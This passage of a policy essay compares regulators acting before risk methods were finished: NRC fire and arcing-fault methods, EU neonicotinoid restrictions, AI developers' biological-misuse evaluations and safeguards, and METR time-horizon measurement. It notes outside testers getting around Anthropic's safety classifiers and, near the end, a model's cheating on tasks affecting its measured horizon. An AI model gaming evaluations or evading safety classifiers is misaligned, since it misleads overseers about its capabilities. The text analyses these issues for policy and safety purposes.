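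The NRC was right to retire the interim position before the new report was final. Both methods were unfinished, but the draft was based on tests, and very few tests supported the interim position. Keeping the interim position would have allowed a credit of up to 50 when the NRC's own research supported a much smaller one. The weakness in the NRC's earlier approach was that the interim position had no expiry date, so plants could build it into their licensing while the research was under way.

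The NRC noted in the draft report that many plants had installed the detectors or planned to, often because they expected a lower risk estimate. Gallucci suggested that, without the credit, some might have had to make other changes to qualify for NFPA 805. He assumed that the fires receiving the credit made up 6% to 60% of a plant's fire risk. If the true credit is 5 instead of 50, these fires are ten times as risky as the plant calculated. By his method, the plant's total fire risk would then be 1.5 to 6.4 times its earlier estimate. The upper figure is for a plant where cabinet fires dominate the risk and all of them received the full credit.

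The interim position required plants that used the credit to keep their risk analyses up to date with new research, and to revise them if the detectors proved less effective than assumed. Neither Anderson's letter nor the NRC's October reply mentions reopening a license, and the detectors remained useful. In May 2024, the NRC and EPRI published a supplement to NUREG-2180 to make it consistent with newer fire methods.

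### Arcing faults and a method under revision

The NRC faced a different problem with high-energy arcing faults, in which current jumps through the air inside electrical equipment and causes an explosion. The 2005 method covered these faults in switchgear, the cabinets that hold large circuit breakers, and the 2010 supplement added bus ducts, the enclosed metal bars that carry heavy currents. Both relied on data from only a few events, and international tests later suggested that the damage could extend further than the method assumed.

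While the NRC and EPRI revised the method, the NRC had to decide whether operating plants needed immediate action. In 2021 it applied its instruction for emergent issues, which also covers problems like the one at Fort Calhoun. In *Using An Integrated Risk-Informed Decision-Making Process to Address High Energy Arcing Fault*, Weerakkody describes how a team ran both the existing method and the draft at two plants.

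The draft method changed the results at the two plants in opposite directions. At the first, the estimated core damage frequency from arcing faults fell from 14 to 2.2 per million years, mainly because the draft method gave credit for fire barriers around cables and for equipment that interrupts the current quickly. At the second, it rose from 0.5 to 34 per million years because the draft method assumed a larger damage zone around bus ducts. The existing method had therefore overestimated the frequency at one plant and underestimated it at the other, so no single correction factor could have fixed it.

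The team also made a rough estimate without using either method. They counted six serious arcing faults in about 1,200 years of reactor operation, or about 0.005 per year. They multiplied this by 0.001, a deliberately high estimate of the chance that such a fault leads to core damage, and got an average for US plants of five core-damage events per million years of reactor operation. The team concluded that the overall increase in risk did not justify new requirements. The NRC's managers endorsed the team's recommendations to send plants an information notice and brief inspectors.

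The decision not to impose a rule on every plant was reasonable, but the evidence for requiring nothing of plants like the second one was weaker. The second plant's increase of more than 30 per million years is far above the one per million that the NRC treats as very low. Weerakkody explains that the analysis of that plant was simpler and more pessimistic, which may account for part of the increase. But the team had identified a warning sign at some plants, where protective equipment takes a long time to cut the current to a bus duct fault. The NRC could have required those plants to check their own risk without waiting for the final method.

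The comparison was more useful for setting priorities. At both plants a few scenarios accounted for much of the risk, so the owners could concentrate maintenance on the equipment involved. This use relies on the relative size of the risks, but the old method would have ranked the second plant's bus ducts too low.

### What counts as approval

In 1979 the NRC's staff had only a few paragraphs of instructions on when they could use PRA results. A new method can now gain approval in several ways, which differ in who examines it and who may use it afterward.

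Approving a method through a license amendment has the narrowest effect, because the approval covers only one plant. A company applies to change its license and explains the method it used, and the staff accept or reject the method as part of their decision. Another company can cite the decision as a precedent but has to show that the method suits its own plant.

A topical report is a separate document that covers a method or other safety topic many plants might use. A manufacturer or industry group submits it, and the NRC staff write an evaluation that sets out the conditions for its use. Plants that meet those conditions can cite the report without a new review of the method. The interim fire answers offered much the same convenience after a shorter review.

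Consensus standards work differently because they mostly specify what a PRA must achieve and leave the choice of method to the analyst. Peer reviewers then judge whether the analysis meets the standard. NRC's *Risk Informed Activities Completed* (2022) shows how slowly standards can be developed and endorsed. Of the PRA standards it lists for existing reactors, the NRC had endorsed only one, in its 2009 version, although the engineering societies had updated it in 2013. The standards for later stages of an accident and for shut-down reactors were still at the trial stage.

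Regulatory Guide 1.200 identifies the standards and peer review procedures that the NRC accepts as evidence that a PRA is good enough to support its decisions. Revision 3, published in December 2020, also endorsed parts of an industry document on "newly developed methods", which depart fundamentally from current practice and have not yet won general acceptance. The document sets requirements for peer review of the methods themselves.

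This lets companies adopt a new method before the standard is updated, but it also gives more responsibility to reviewers organized by the industry. An industry panel accepted ERIN's cabinet method and the NRC did not, which is a reason for some caution. NRC staff can still question a method when a company relies on it in an application, but they are less likely to find a fault if the peer review is meant to spare them from examining the details.

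Approval by any of these routes does not guarantee that a method has strong evidence. The 2009 credit for smoke detectors was an official staff position that plants could use in licensing, but it had less evidence than the conference paper that contradicted it.

### The cost of waiting and the new deadlines

Formal review can take years. In 2016 a speaker told the Commission that the average review of a topical report had grown from 14 to 51 months. That average does not separate the staff's work from time spent waiting for applicants to answer questions, and a few stalled reports could have raised it. But a company that needed a new method for a project could not easily plan around a review of more than four years, so it would have had to use an older method or ask for approval at a single plant.

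Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, directs the NRC to replace its flexible review schedules with fixed deadlines. The NRC must decide on applications to build and operate a new reactor within 18 months, and on applications to keep an existing one running within a year. The order also calls for deadlines on license amendments and other activities that companies request, a category broad enough to include topical reports. Limits on the fees the NRC can charge are meant to enforce the deadlines. The NRC must issue the final rules by 23 November 2026.

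If topical report reviews still took 51 months, a company that submitted a new method together with its reactor application would have to wait almost three years after the licensing deadline for a decision on the method. The company would have a strong incentive to use approved methods, even outdated ones, or to get new ones reviewed well before applying. The staff would have an incentive to accept an unfamiliar method for one plant, with conditions, instead of deciding whether it was sound in general.

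Deadlines could improve method review if they make companies submit complete evidence earlier and stop the staff from pursuing questions that would not change the decision. But deadlines do not produce missing test data. In that case, the staff can refuse the method, require a second calculation with the old method, as they did for fire frequencies, or approve the new one only until a fixed date, by which someone must have done the tests.

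## The European pesticide bans and the unadopted bee guidance

In May 2013 the European Commission restricted three insecticides to protect bees, although the method for assessing the risk to them was unfinished. The manufacturers sued, and two courts had to decide whether a regulator may tighten a rule before the method for assessing the risk is finished.

The restricted insecticides were clothianidin, imidacloprid and thiamethoxam, all from the neonicotinoid family. In *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2018), the General Court of the European Union found that the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU agency that assesses pesticide risks, had relied on an earlier scientific opinion and had not applied its new draft bee guidance as a method. The manufacturers, Bayer and Syngenta, had claimed that EFSA used the guidance to some extent, and PAN Europe (2018), a campaign group that took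 part in the case, described the restrictions as based on it.

### How the EU approves a pesticide

The Commission must approve a pesticide's active substance for the whole EU, and each member state must then authorize the products that contain it. EFSA assesses the risk, while the Commission decides how much risk is acceptable and puts its proposal to a committee of member states. A company seeking approval must show that its substance meets the criteria.

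A regulation that took effect in June 2011 added a criterion for bees. Either honeybees' exposure must be negligible, or the substance must have no unacceptable acute or chronic effects on the survival and development of colonies, including effects on larvae and behavior. The EU had added the three neonicotinoids to its approved list between 2006 and 2008, under an older directive without this wording.

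The European Commission may review a substance's approval at any time, but it then has to show that the substance no longer meets the criteria. NRC staff face a similar burden when they want to impose a new requirement on a licensed reactor. The European Commission's burden is lighter because it needs only "solid and convincing evidence" that raises reasonable doubt about whether the substance still qualifies.

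### Why the older bee tests fell short

Neonicotinoids revealed gaps in the existing test scheme, which came from the European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organisation (EPPO). Farmers often apply these insecticides as a seed coating, and the growing plant takes up the chemical. Bees may then be exposed to small amounts over a long period through nectar and pollen, dust from sowing, or guttation fluid, the droplets that young plants exude. After misuse of these products killed honeybee colonies in 2008 and 2009, the Commission asked EFSA to review how the scheme dealt with chronic exposure, low doses, guttation and cumulative risk.

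EFSA published its opinion on 23 May 2012. It found weaknesses in laboratory and field tests. It also found a lack of guidance for bumblebees and solitary bees, and proposed a separate scheme for them. It wanted better ways to measure sublethal effects, which harm bees without killing them. EFSA drew on a large body of published research but ran no experiments of its own.

Three studies from early 2012 had increased the concern. As the General Court summarizes them, the first tracked honeybees with radio tags and found that thiamethoxam stopped many from returning to the hive, enough to put a colony at risk. In the second, bumblebee colonies exposed to imidacloprid grew more slowly and produced fewer queens. The third found that honeybees foraged less after exposure to imidacloprid or clothianidin.

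EFSA cautioned that these studies used higher concentrations than are normally found in nectar. For clothianidin and thiamethoxam, however, the dose might have been lower than what a bee takes in over a day. The studies were a good reason to review the approvals, but they did not measure the risk in the field.

A guidance document was supposed to turn this research into a procedure. It would state how much harm to bees was tolerable, which is a political choice, and set the numerical values at which a substance fails. EFSA published a draft in September 2012 and an amended version on 4 July 2013, six weeks after the Commission adopted the restrictions. Member states had to approve the guidance before it could formally apply.

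### An assessment without agreed criteria

In April 2012 the Commission told EFSA to reassess the neonicotinoids by the end of the year. It knew the bee guidance would not be ready, so it asked EFSA to consider the opinion instead. The former head of EFSA's pesticides unit later told a UK parliamentary committee that EFSA had lacked agreed criteria, because what counts as safe "is not just a scientific question". EFSA therefore often had to write that it could not complete the assessment.

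Bee assessments have three tiers: laboratory tests, semi-field tests, and field trials that compare treated and untreated colonies. Higher-tier tests can rule out a risk that laboratory tests cannot. But new higher-tier tests needed the missing guidance, so EFSA relied mainly on tier 1 tests, along with existing field studies.

Syngenta complained that changing one assumption could reverse a tier 1 result. EFSA estimated the dust from sowing oilseed rape using rates of up to 8 kilograms of seed per hectare, while Syngenta considered 4 the realistic maximum. If exposure rises in proportion to the sowing rate, a rate of 8 gives twice the estimate that 4 does. If the assumed share of dust that settles where bees can meet it is also double the true share, the two assumptions together make the estimate four times as high. The judges accepted the higher rates because the rates came from the member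 states and farmers could legally use them.

The share of dust is more troubling because EFSA used 2.7% for oilseed rape and the finished 2013 guidance set a lower figure, which would have reduced at least this estimate. EFSA had warned that such values came from a draft guidance document and might change. The Commission said they came from a document by its own health department, not from EFSA's bee guidance.

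The General Court allowed EFSA to cite data compiled in the draft bee guidance, but not to treat the draft's proposals as binding before the member states had approved them. That distinction works well for measured residues in pollen, which are the same whoever compiles them, but less well for an assumed share of dust, which can determine whether a pesticide use passes the risk assessment.

In January 2013, EFSA identified high acute risks to bees from dust in several crops, from nectar and pollen in crops such as oilseed rape, and from guttation in maize treated with thiamethoxam. Three of the four available field studies on guttation also pointed to an acute risk when the maize emerged. For many other uses, and for the long-term survival of colonies, EFSA could not tell whether there was a risk.

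The Commission adopted the restrictions on 24 May 2013. They banned most uses on about 100 crops, including oilseed rape, sunflowers and maize, except in greenhouses and for leaf treatment after flowering. They also banned amateur use and treatment of cereals sown between January and June. The Commission promised to begin reviewing new evidence within two years.

Restricting the pesticides was easier than adopting the guidance for assessing them. The member states voted twice on the restrictions without reaching the required majority for or against, which left the Commission free to adopt them. The guidance could not apply until the member states approved it, so their disagreement kept it from taking effect.

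### The companies' objection and the courts' answers

Bayer and Syngenta argued that the EU had judged their products by criteria that did not exist when the companies applied for approval. Even during the review, the companies could not know which tests to run, and the Commission did not dispute this. This made gaps in the data inevitable, and the companies thought they would lose regardless of how risky their products were. Syngenta wanted reviewers to use a new method only once it was final and producers had had time to generate the required data. Otherwise, it argued, any new draft could make an old application incomplete and put the approval in doubt.

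This fairness argument against unfinished methods is stronger than the usual complaint about changing requirements, because the companies could not have complied even if they had known a change was coming.

The General Court dismissed both cases on 17 May 2018. The regulation requires EFSA to use the guidance available at the time of application, but the judges held that this rule covers new approvals, not reviews. A company preparing an application needs to know in advance what data to collect, whereas the Commission starts a review because new knowledge has raised concern, and ignoring that knowledge would defeat the purpose of the review. The judges found it hard to accept that a review might have to use methods more than ten years old. The Commission had also never promised to keep using the EPPO scheme.

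The judges accepted that waiting would probably have given the Commission a more accurate assessment and that EFSA's conclusions might contain "false alarms". But they estimated that the guidance would have taken at least two years and the field tests up to two more. If the companies had started testing using the draft, the delay might have been two and a half to three years. Given the warning signs and the importance of pollinators, the Commission could reasonably decide that even the shorter delay was too long.

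The estimate appears to have been optimistic, since the guidance still lacked approval in February 2017, almost five years after the Commission ordered the reassessment. Field tests would have taken another one to two years, so a decision based on the finished method could not have come before 2018. The companies were in effect asking the Commission to delay its decision with no known end date.

EU courts give the Commission wide discretion on technical questions and intervene only if it has made a manifest error, so the ruling does not establish that the Commission made the best choice. A court that weighed the evidence itself might have preferred narrower restrictions.

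Bayer appealed, but Syngenta did not. In *Bayer CropScience and Bayer v Commission* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union agreed that the General Court had distorted one of Bayer's arguments. Bayer had wanted EFSA to follow the guidance in force at the time of the review, which was the EPPO scheme as updated in 2010, rather than the guidance from the time of its application. That is a much more reasonable request, because it would not have limited the review to the science available at the date of approval.

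The Court of Justice nevertheless ruled against Bayer, holding that a review may rest on any new scientific or technical knowledge, "regardless of the source or document from which it comes". EFSA had identified weaknesses in the EPPO scheme and could rely on its own opinion to find risks that the scheme might have missed. The Commission did not have to wait for studies already under way or give Bayer time to carry out new ones. Once the Commission had produced solid evidence for doubt, Bayer had to show that its substance met the criteria.

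These answers are convincing about the old scheme but less so about the data gaps. A gap that nobody could have filled is little evidence of whether a pesticide is dangerous. The findings of acute risk were a much better basis for action, and restricting only the uses with those findings would have been harder to criticize as unfair. But it would also have left bees exposed to uses that EFSA could not clear, even though the law required evidence of safety for bees.

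### What the precautionary principle allowed and required

The precautionary principle is a general principle of EU law. It allows an authority to act against a risk before anyone has fully demonstrated that the risk exists or how serious it is. A precaution that later proves excessive does not violate the principle, because such errors are part of acting under uncertainty. The General Court nevertheless set several conditions:

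- Scientific experts must assess the risk as thoroughly as possible, using the best data available.
- The data must adequately support the existence of a risk. Conjecture is not enough, and the authority may not demand zero risk.
- The measures must be proportionate, non-discriminatory and consistent with similar measures.
- The authority must consider the benefits and costs both of acting and of doing nothing.

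The companies also had a right to comment, and the judges considered the time they were given sufficient. The companies had only nine days after EFSA published its conclusions, but they had received a nearly identical version in December, which gave them 35 days in all.

After the ruling, Syngenta still said that the Commission had relied on a "hypothetical risk", according to AGDAILY's *Bayer, Syngenta disappointed by EU neonicotinoids court ruling*. The judges had rejected that description because EFSA's scientific assessment had identified specific risks.

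The companies had also pointed to monitoring on farms, which they said showed no harm to colonies. The General Court replied that monitoring can reveal a risk but cannot prove there is none, because it has no untreated control group and many other factors affect the bees. Similarly, in AI capability evaluations, failing a safety test is stronger evidence than passing one. Still, extensive monitoring that never found harm would be some evidence against a large effect, and the judges accepted that consistent results of this kind could cast doubt on the three studies.

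### Why BASF won on fipronil

On the same day, the General Court of the European Union largely upheld BASF's challenge to EU restrictions on another insecticide, fipronil. It did so because the Commission had imposed the restrictions without first assessing their impact, according to the court's press release, *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions* (2018).

Bayer and Syngenta had made the same complaint and lost. In their case the Commission could point to an internal note of 21 January 2013 for the commissioner responsible. An annex to the note summarized an industry-commissioned study of how a neonicotinoid ban would affect the economy, employment and the environment. In the annex, the Commission also admitted that it had no complete overview of the alternative products available to farmers.

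The judges did not require a formal report or precise figures. They noted that several countries had already suspended some uses without reporting harm to farming, and that member states could permit a banned use for up to 120 days if farmers had no alternative.

The impact assessment requirement was easy to meet, since an annex to an internal note was enough, but the fipronil ruling shows that it was still binding. Although scientific uncertainty could excuse an incomplete risk assessment, the Commission still had to consider the effects of its own measure.

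### The 2018 bans and the fate of the guidance

In April 2018, shortly before the ruling, the member states backed extending the neonicotinoid ban to all outdoor crops, as Farmers Weekly's *Top EU court upholds ban on neonicotinoids* reported. The new regulations on imidacloprid and clothianidin followed on 29 May, and Bayer did not challenge them.

EFSA had updated its assessments that February, this time applying its 2013 guidance, which the member states had still not endorsed. The neonicotinoid rulings concern the 2013 restrictions, for which EFSA had not applied the guidance, so they do not settle whether a ban may rest on an unadopted method. A challenger could have cited the General Court's view that EFSA was not allowed to apply the draft as a binding method. The Commission could have answered with the Court of Justice's broader wording from 2021, under which the source of the knowledge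 does not matter.

The stricter rules of 2018 suggest that the earlier restrictions were not simply a false alarm. They are weaker evidence that the bee guidance was sound, because EFSA used that guidance to reach its new conclusions.

The member states first discussed the guidance in December 2013 and planned to bring it into force on 1 January 2015. They postponed it several times because some disagreed with the Commission on key points. In 2018 Pesticide Action Network pointed out that many member states had still not endorsed it, according to Courthouse News. EFSA published a revised version in May 2023, ten years after the first, and it too needed the member states' endorsement before it could formally apply.

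## Biological misuse tests for AI models, 2025–2026

The European Commission restricted three pesticides before EFSA could say how much they harmed bee colonies. Anthropic and OpenAI faced a similar decision in 2025, when each suspected that a new model might help a novice make a biological weapon but could not show that it would. Both released their models with extra safeguards, under policies they had written and using tests they had chosen. A much better test, a laboratory trial with 153 novices, was published in February 2026 and found no clear benefit from AI.

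### What the tests measure

Anthropic's policy set its capability threshold for weapons at the ability to "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's policy set its "High" threshold at the ability to give a novice meaningful help in causing severe biological harm. Testing either ability directly would require asking novices to make a weapon, so evaluators use substitute tests.

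The cheapest tests are knowledge tests, which compare a model's written answers with experts'. One of the best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, written by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, which has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Experts averaged 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virologists in their own specialties. But METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out that it remained unclear what a novice could do with such a model. A novice may not know what to ask, may not recognize a wrong answer, and still has to do the work by hand.

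In expert probing, specialists try to get dangerous help from a version of the model that does not refuse. Unlike a fixed list of questions, this method lets them follow up on promising answers. For OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company's safety report on a model that can browse the web and run software, seven experts each spent three to five hours probing the model. They thought it would mainly help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. They also found errors that could delay a semi-experienced attacker by months. Their views on how the model would affect novices are informed opinions from experts. Conditions can also change during a test. While SecureBio was assessing the agent, the product apparently changed and began answering after one short step of reasoning, and its scores on some questions fell below o3's.

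A trial that compares people with and without the model measures more directly how much the model helps them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 describes one in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet averaged 25%, and those who also had Opus 4 averaged 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had concluded that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk.

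The result was below 2.8, but the margin was thin for such small groups. If the internet group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been about 2.9. The trial also could not have reached the upper mark, because perfect plans would have scored only four times the internet group's average. It could clear the model or leave it in doubt, but it could not show that the model was over the threshold. It also tested only written plans, which Anthropic called a much weaker substitute for a real attack, which also requires materials, persistence and practical skill.

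The other tests of Opus 4 gave mixed results.

| Test | Result for Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with people | 2.53 times the internet group's score | Up to 2.8 acceptable, 5 or more a significant added risk |
| Two long virology tasks done by the model | 0.83 and 0.72, over five attempts | Below 0.5 rules out danger, above 0.8 indicates it |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Above the expert average | Expert average, 22.1% |
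| Questions on weapons knowledge | Better than experts on 17 of 33 | 27 of 33 |
| Four sets of laboratory questions | At or above human level on three | All four |

Some of these results were not very informative. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model that Anthropic had released with ordinary safeguards, had already beaten the experts on the virology test. Anthropic also considered the grading of the weapons questions unreliable. The long virology tasks were more informative, and one of the two scores was in the range that indicated danger.

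### Two decisions made in doubt

Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections it had never before applied to a released model. It had not determined that the model needed them. Anthropic said in its announcement that its policy required stronger protections unless it had established that a model was far enough below the threshold. EU law took a similar precautionary approach by requiring evidence that a pesticide was safe for bees.

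The tests still affected the outcome. Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, at the same time under the ordinary ASL-2 protections. In the planning trial, its users had scored 1.70 times as high as the internet group, and Deloitte's experts had found it clearly less capable than Opus 4.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives two further reasons for acting early. The company wanted the protections ready before a model definitely needed them, and it expected to improve them through use. Anthropic was still evaluating Opus 4 and might return to ASL-2 if the model proved to be below the threshold. The announcement set no date for that decision and did not specify what evidence would be enough. The NRC's credit for smoke detectors also had no end date, but the danger there was that a relaxed requirement would last too long.

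OpenAI followed on 17 July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biological and chemical capability. Fortune (2025) reported that this was the first OpenAI product with that rating. OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could give a novice the help described in its threshold. It argued that earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and that several improvements that each looked minor could together take a model past it.

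This is a good argument against comparing each model only with its predecessor. But it could also justify a High rating for any slightly better model, regardless of its test results. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on one set of virology questions, and on questions about faulty laboratory procedures it scored below the median of 19 scientists with doctorates. The case for the rating depended more on SecureBio's finding that the agent was better at tasks that required searching many sources.

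*Risky Business*, published by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision to act without definitive evidence as a model for other developers. OpenAI repeated the rating for GPT-5 in almost the same words and later took a similar approach to cyber capability.

### What the safeguards cost users

The main ASL-3 safeguard for users is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that scan Opus 4's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of content. At first they covered only biological weapons. They sometimes block legitimate requests and take extra computing power to run. Anthropic expected few false positives and "moderate" extra computing, but gave no figures for either in its announcement. Vetted organizations could get exemptions from some of the blocking.

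OpenAI's safeguards had a more obvious downside for biologists. The company trained the agent never to give detailed practical help on "dual-use" topics, which could serve either medicine or weapons. OpenAI's high-risk category included some research on vaccines and treatments. Automated monitors scanned all of the agent's traffic, and OpenAI could ban users it suspected of trying to make a weapon and, in extreme cases, report them to the police. When the agent launched, the company was still building a program to give trusted researchers fuller access, so some of them probably lost useful help in the meantime.

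Safeguards do burden users, but much less than withholding the model would. In the draft test's worked example, the loss was 100 for releasing a dangerous system and 10 for refusing a safe one. Suppose that safeguards impose a loss of 1 on users and prevent 80% of the harm. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, the expected loss is 1 + 20p with safeguards and 100p without them, so safeguards are better than unprotected release once p exceeds 1.25%. If p is 10%, the expected loss is 3 with safeguards, 9 if the developer withholds the model, and 10 if it releases the model unprotected.

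The 80% figure is doubtful because outside testers had already found a few potentially effective ways around Anthropic's classifiers, though the company said it could fix these weaknesses. If the safeguards prevented only 20% of the harm, p would have to exceed 5%. Even so, a developer needs much less evidence to add a filter than a regulator would need to ban a product.

### The laboratory trial

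The planning trial had left open whether a novice could do the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a laboratory from June to August 2025. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The participants, mostly undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The organizers gave them objectives and safety training but no instructions for the tasks.

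All 153 participants could use the internet, and 77 of them, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety classifiers turned off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The models included Opus 4, so the trial is directly relevant to Anthropic's decision.

Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). When planning the study, the team had assumed rates of about 40% and 19%, respectively. In a separate survey, experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

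With so few successes, the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have had only a 36% chance of producing a statistically significant result. The ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Three more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio to about 1.4.

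The group with AI models did slightly better on other measures. It was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. On one hands-on task, growing cells, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. But the people who used the models most did no better on that task than the others, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The results are quite different when the tasks are done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices who had up to 13 hours with models of the same generation made large gains, enough to beat experts on several tests. The models often scored higher alone than with a novice using them. On the virology test, Hindustan Times reports that novices with AI scored 28%, while the latest models alone scored 55% to 61%. A developer who uses a model's own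 score to estimate what a novice could do will therefore probably overstate the danger, at least until novices get better at using the models.

### What the interval settles

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model is right, the true figure has a 95% probability of lying in that range.

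The interval includes both 1 (no effect) and 2 (a doubled success rate), so the trial did not establish that AI raised the success rate 1.4 times or that the models were useless. The same analysis gives an 85.5% probability that the models helped at least slightly. It gives only about a 2.5% probability that the ratio is above 2.62, so a fivefold gain would be very surprising for these novices and these models.

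The team chose this analysis after the planned one proved too weak, which calls for some caution, although other versions of the statistical model gave broadly similar overall estimates. That 2.62 is below Anthropic's limit of 2.8 does not show that Opus 4 is safe, because Anthropic's ratio compared scores for a complete written plan, while the trial's ratio describes success on a single task. If AI independently multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of three steps, the combined gain would be about 2.9. The trial's data do not show gains building up this way, since the estimate for the whole core sequence was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. But a real project would also involve steps the trial left out, including obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

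Statistics also cannot determine how much help is "significant". In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, forecasters associated a fivefold gain in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. On that view, a gain of 1.4 times would matter much less, though an outbreak could be so deadly that even a small increase in its likelihood would be serious.

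### Was the precaution a false alarm?

For Opus 4 it probably was, if "significantly assist" means multiplying a novice's chances several times. That does not make the decision wrong, because Anthropic had to decide in May 2025, before the trial began, and its own test had come close to the limit. With the invented losses above, safeguards would still be the better choice if the trial had cut the chance of danger from 10% to 3%. The expected loss would be 1.6 with safeguards and 3 without them.

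Waiting for the trial would not have helped much either. Participants had access to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks, and Hong and colleagues published the results six months after the work ended, when newer models were already in use. The researchers warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst the most advanced models could do. A company that waited for a trial of each model before adding safeguards would often get the results after it had replaced the model.

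Later work gives a reason to doubt that the result applies to newer models. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the chat records and laboratory notebooks for one of the core tasks. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials for the task chose correctly. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong materials in their last attempt, and four others had used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 did. The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore about 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count.

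Many participants thus failed before manual skill could matter, often after a model gave them bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. The 41% may be too optimistic for novices in general, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Correct advice from a newer model weakens the claim that lack of practical skill will keep novices from succeeding however good the models become, but it does not show that a novice would follow the advice successfully. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues on more general grounds that biosecurity specialists rely too heavily on that barrier. The trial gives this argument some support, since more than half of the internet-only group grew cells without any teaching.

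The precaution had a different weakness in that Anthropic never said what result would end it. A developer could, for example, commit in advance to dropping the safeguards if a trial of a stated size puts the upper limit of the gain below a stated figure. Without such a commitment, a temporary measure can keep burdening users whatever the evidence shows.

### The thresholds in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a new version of its policy with two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers known weapons and keeps the earlier standard of significant help to people with basic technical training, while CB-2 covers novel weapons. The new policy also puts less weight on tests that rule a capability in or out and more on an overall judgment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a set of unofficial notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

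That model was the first Anthropic assessed under the new policy. *CB Threat Models*, from the same notes, records that the model had probably crossed CB-1, since it could give specific, usable information that saved even experts a lot of time. Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5 treats it as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic later gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5.

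In about a year, the company went from being unable to rule out that a model had crossed the lower threshold to thinking that one probably had. It changed its view without new laboratory evidence about novices. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using that year's models. A model that saves experts time also may not enable beginners. The CB-1 finding is plausible given how much the models have improved, but it is still a judgment about what novices could do.

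CB-2 is harder to test, because few people have the relevant expertise and the weapons do not yet exist. Anthropic has also changed the wording of the threshold, which used to describe help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that a model now meets the threshold if it could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. The new version is more precise, but it also seems to set a higher bar, and Anthropic changed it while its models were getting closer to the threshold. By contrast, a pesticide manufacturer could not have rewritten the EU's criteria for bees during a review.

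In June 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 was below CB-2, but said this judgment was much less clear than for its earlier models. It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It also judged the later Claude Mythos 5.1 to be below CB-2. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for that decision, notes that the decision depended on evaluations that require a lot of expert labor. The newest automated CB-2 test that the reviewers knew of dated from May.

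In 2025, doubt about the lower threshold was enough for Anthropic to apply the stronger protections. In 2026, it acknowledged more doubt than before about the higher threshold but still classified Mythos 5 as below it. The 2025 rule required the company to establish that a model was far enough below a threshold, and such an uncertain judgment might not have met that requirement.

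## Time-horizon measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026

A model that helps novices make weapons becomes dangerous mainly when the public can use it, but one that can do AI research may be dangerous earlier, because its developer can use it to help build the next model before release. If this speeds up progress enough, safety work may not keep up. METR's best-known measure of progress toward that point is the time horizon. In June 2026, METR's estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating.

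### From task times to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time-horizon method, which measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time.

METR first times people. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses an expert's estimate. The model then attempts each task several times, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results. METR (2026) gives the formula in a post on its modeling assumptions. It is equivalent to

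p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

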